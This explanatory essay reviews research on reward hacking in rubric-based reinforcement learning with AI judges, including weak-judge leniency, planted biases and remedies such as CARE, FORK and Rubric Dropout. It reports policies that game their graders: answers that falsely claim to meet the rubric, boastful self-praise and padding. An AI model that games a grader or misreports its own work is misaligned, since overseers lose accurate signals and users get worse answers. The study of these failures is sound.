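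These items are much closer to rules than "the answer is helpful" is, but a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets them. If an answer says that heating water produces more ions, a chemist could infer that the reaction absorbs heat, but the judge has to decide whether that counts as mentioning it. The tax practitioners in Cuccia's experiment met a strict numerical threshold by reading the evidence generously, and a judge can read an answer generously to decide that it meets an item.

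Training on a rubric can therefore go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit an item that the answer does not meet, or it may apply every item correctly when the rubric does not cover something that matters, like the claim about acidic water.

Yes-or-no items also produce ties, and when all the answers to a request have the same score, training has no basis for reinforcing one over another. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no judging with marking each item from 0 to 10. Marks produced fewer ties and led to a better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the more capable of two judges, marks led to a better policy in 7 of 8, even though they were less accurate than the yes-or-no decisions when checked against stronger models. The improvements were small, but they suggest that making each item more like a rule can leave the policy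 with less to learn from.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on about 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items, while the strong judge agreed on about 92 percent of both.

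Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the checklist items for which the policy had just begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the figures below are probably too low.

| Judge used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
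| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The weak judge's scores for the policy kept rising after the panel's scores for the same answers had levelled off. The strong judge stopped the growth in wrong credits, though around a fifth of new credits were still wrong.

The panel also consists of AI judges, so it may share some of the training judges' blind spots. But the results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

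The researchers also had a model sort, by cause, about 53,000 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36 percent, the checklist item asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge treated as present something the answer had left unstated or unsupported. In the other 29 percent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three causes accounted for almost the same shares of each judge's mistakes.

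A judge that is accurate before training may not stay accurate, because training changes the answers it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without access to the correct answers rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first, but only 17 percent as the model writing them became stronger.

Having a panel of three frontier models check every item is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrowed while training taught the policy what the rubrics asked for. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the training judge's score gave no such warning, because it was still rising near the end of training.

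### Which weaknesses a policy finds

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their system, CHERRL, gives each answer the score

J_biased = J_unbiased + αb,

where J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score on the rubric. The value of b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. With a bias towards self-praise, a boastful answer that deserves 0.3 gets 0.8 and beats a plain answer that deserves 0.7. The policy trains on J_biased, while the researchers watch J_unbiased to see whether its answers are improving. (J_unbiased comes from an AI judge as well, so it has only the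 biases that the judge already had.)

A small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained in eight runs, one for each combination of four biases and two sets of requests. The sets were VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, with an odds ratio in brackets.

| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
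|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 (1.02) |
| A particular layout | 301 (0.86) | Never |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. Suppose 20 percent of good answers and 32 percent of poor ones contained self-praise. The odds are 0.25 and 0.47, so the ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

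Training reinforces whole answers, so it also reinforces whatever good answers tend to contain. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training for quality probably discouraged it at first, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The policy exploited the blessings and particular words much sooner. These were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, or more common.

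There were only six runs, and the order doesn't match the ratios perfectly, since the blessings came before the words despite a slightly lower ratio. The ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy uses a feature. The researchers suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because the features they rewarded were too rare in those kinds of answer, and that much longer training might have uncovered them. This would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy first exploits tricks it already uses fairly often.

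Exploiting a bias made the policy worse at its task. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1, although a developer who inspected that run at step 400 would have found little wrong.

Comparing answers from different stages of training may help detect exploitation. An AI agent that did this, without access to the unbiased scores, estimated when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs.

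### Answers that declare their own success

The bias in *OPD Before RL* was not introduced deliberately. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric-based training, and the conventional way went wrong. In that method, a larger model was shown each rubric and instructed to write answers that would maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. The small model learned to imitate these answers and then trained against an AI judge, Qwen3-32B.

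One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The small model described a derivation without supplying it, and claimed that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave the answer full marks. A model prepared the other way wrote out formulas and got 0.65.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged claims of this kind in 75 percent of the small model's answers to science questions. The researchers had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers, telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each item. The average score across all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. They then removed credit where, for example, the quotation was missing or was only a heading, which lowered the average to 0.40. Over both steps, the flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 each.

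The judge could evidently tell a derivation from a claim to have written one. But under its original prompt it answered only true or false on each item, with no explanation, and it accepted the claims much as courts accepted employers' policies without examining them. The false usage policy in Liu and colleagues' study also stated the conclusion a judge should reach.

The trick also weakened the training signal. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks from the rubric on 41 percent of questions, so those scores could not help the policy improve.

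The researchers think the model may have picked up these claims from the larger model's answers and then had them reinforced by training. In the alternative method, the small model writes its own answers and the larger model guides its choice of each word. With this method, only 1.7 percent of the small model's answers contained such claims, and regrading barely changed its score.

The conventional method still had this problem without the instruction to maximise the score. In another run, the model began to write instructions for answering the question instead of answering it. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

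### Meeting the items and writing worse answers

The second failure appeared even with a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model's answers before and after training with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

The panel rated the answers on seven-point scales without the rubric. Training raised their scores for completeness by 1.07 points, but lowered those for conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The policy had learned to include more of what the rubrics listed, but also a lot of other material.

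The researchers suspect this happened because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9 percent rewarded it for avoiding something or getting its facts right. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer should mention but much harder to list every way an answer could ramble or mislead. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, 76 percent of the weight rewarded inclusion.

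Judges without a rubric can also be wrong, since they give the kind of overall verdict that policies learned to game in Liu and colleagues' study. But nobody had trained this policy against them. Length bias cannot explain why they preferred the shorter answers, because AI judges tend to favour long ones. Doctors comparing the two sets of answers would provide better evidence.

A stronger judge reduced this problem too, but did not solve it. Training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science, compared with 1.0 and 0.3 with the strong judge.

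### Remedies for a lenient judge

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A remedy that helps the judge apply a rubric's items may do nothing about an item missing from the rubric.

Requiring the judge to quote the answer for each checklist item addresses the problem of credit given wrongly. A quotation is harder to fake than a general claim of success because a program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer. In *OPD Before RL*, most of the fall in the score came from the new instructions, which included the quotation requirement, and the automatic check added little.

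However, the researchers regraded answers the policy had already written, so it had no chance to adapt. In Liu and colleagues' study, the policy learned to get past a warning about manipulation. A policy trained against a judge that demands quotations might learn to write one plausible, easily quoted sentence for each checklist item, whether or not the sentence was true.

Quotations also don't help catch errors that no checklist item covers. The answer about water could supply an exact quotation for every item it met and still wrongly claim that hot water is acidic.

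### Remedies for an incomplete rubric

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training. For each request, the method compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote while seeing the rubric. If an AI judge decides that the policy met a rubric item through a trick, the judge rewrites the item or adds a ban, and any later answer that breaks the ban scores zero. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper item.

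In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy returned Python code. The judge could reasonably accept it, so the rubric item was mainly at fault. CARE added an item requiring a broadcast script rather than a programming script.

With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked near step 100 and then declined. Adding two general items against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. CARE was the only method in the study whose win rate was still improving when training ended at step 300.

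CARE needs less foresight than a lawmaker who adds a rule for each new tax shelter, because it examines the policy's best attempt at every step and can respond immediately. The correction takes effect when the same request comes up again, about 94 steps later. But CARE needs a good answer to compare against. Stronger models agreed with 95 percent of its decisions about tricks when it had the reference answer, but only 65 percent when it didn't. It may therefore work worst on requests that no available model can answer properly.

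Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, keep the rubric fixed and change the reward. They call the weighted share of items that an answer meets its recall. Their method, FORK, also splits the answer into sentences and measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. In the simplest version, the reward is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

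Suppose an answer has a recall of 0.8 but a precision of only 0.25, because it is mostly padding. Its reward is 0.38. If cutting the padding raises precision to 0.6 and lowers recall to 0.7, the reward rises to 0.65.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 compared the results with the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Length (untrained = 1) |
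|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Two general items added, on necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 |
| New items added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Precision and recall (FORK) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

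Giving more weight to rubric items about things to avoid barely helped, so the balance of weights probably doesn't fully explain Mahmoud and colleagues' result. The rubrics may have had too few such items, or the wrong ones. Adding new items during training helped little more, though that method compares the policy's answers with the untrained model's and lacks CARE's reference answers.

For the overall preference, a judge compared each answer with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. This is again a standard, and training on it worked almost as well as FORK. However, the final test was also an overall comparison with the untrained model, which favored a policy trained on such comparisons. FORK still won slightly more often and covered more of the rubric, so the checklist seems to have been useful.

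FORK relies on an AI judge to decide which sentences are necessary and correct. The training judge's direct decisions about necessity correlated only moderately with those of stronger models (0.53). FORK instead gives each sentence credit for the checklist items it helps to meet, and splits the credit for each item among all the sentences that help to meet it, so repetition adds little credit. The model being trained could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in assigning credit.

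### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the score at every training step. It scores all answers to a request on the same remaining items, so their scores are comparable. The aim is to stop the model being trained from relying on a shortcut that satisfies one item, such as opening every answer with bullet points to look well organised.

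GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, checked the results on separate benchmarks. In the main medical run without dropout, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge rose to 72 percent.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the best settings raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one. In the science run with the largest model, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Dropping 30 to 50 percent of the items worked best, and dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping none.

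Rubrics often contain overlapping items, which makes random removal less effective. If two items are nearly the same and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar items and removing them together gave better results.

Dropout mainly addresses wrong credits. It reduced the share of items that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected, but it cannot add anything the rubric lacks. The stronger judge also graded with rubrics, so we cannot tell from these results whether a judge without a rubric would prefer the trained model.

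Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model when hiding the criteria reduces gaming. A worker has two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the pay scheme is transparent, the worker has a reason to focus on the easier task. Uncertainty about which task will pay more can lead a worker who dislikes risk to divide effort more evenly, but it also exposes the worker to more risk. In some settings, the benefit of reduced gaming outweighs the harm from the added risk.

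Suppose a worker has ten hours and can finish 10 units an hour of task A or 12 of task B. The employer needs both tasks done but doesn't know which is easier. If each unit pays $1, the worker spends all ten hours on B and earns $120.

Suppose the employer will toss a coin after the work is done and pay $2 a unit for one task and nothing for the other. Working only on B brings in $240 or nothing. The average is still $120, so a worker who cares only about average pay still does only B. A worker who dislikes risk might spend five hours on each task and earn either $100 or $120. The employer then gets both tasks done, and the worker gives up $10 on average. If B were three times as easy as A, splitting the time would cost the worker $100 on average, so fewer people would do it.

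Hiding the criteria works here because the worker dislikes risk, finds neither task much more unpleasant than the other, and has to choose before the coin toss. Something similar may have restrained the Chinese civil servants who did not know who would evaluate them.

Training moves a policy towards answers with a higher average reward, and randomly dropping checklist items leaves the order of those averages roughly unchanged. Training also uses thousands of draws, so good and bad luck tend to even out. If dropping items works, the reason must be something other than risk aversion.

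Yang and colleagues suggest that noise is the reason, though they describe this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. An answer that beats the others on a single item loses its whole advantage whenever that item is missing, so training reinforces it unevenly. An answer that is better on many items keeps some advantage at almost every step.

If this is right, dropout should work best against tricks that satisfy one item. It would be much less effective against an answer that claims to meet the whole rubric, because the judge can still credit that claim on whichever items remain.
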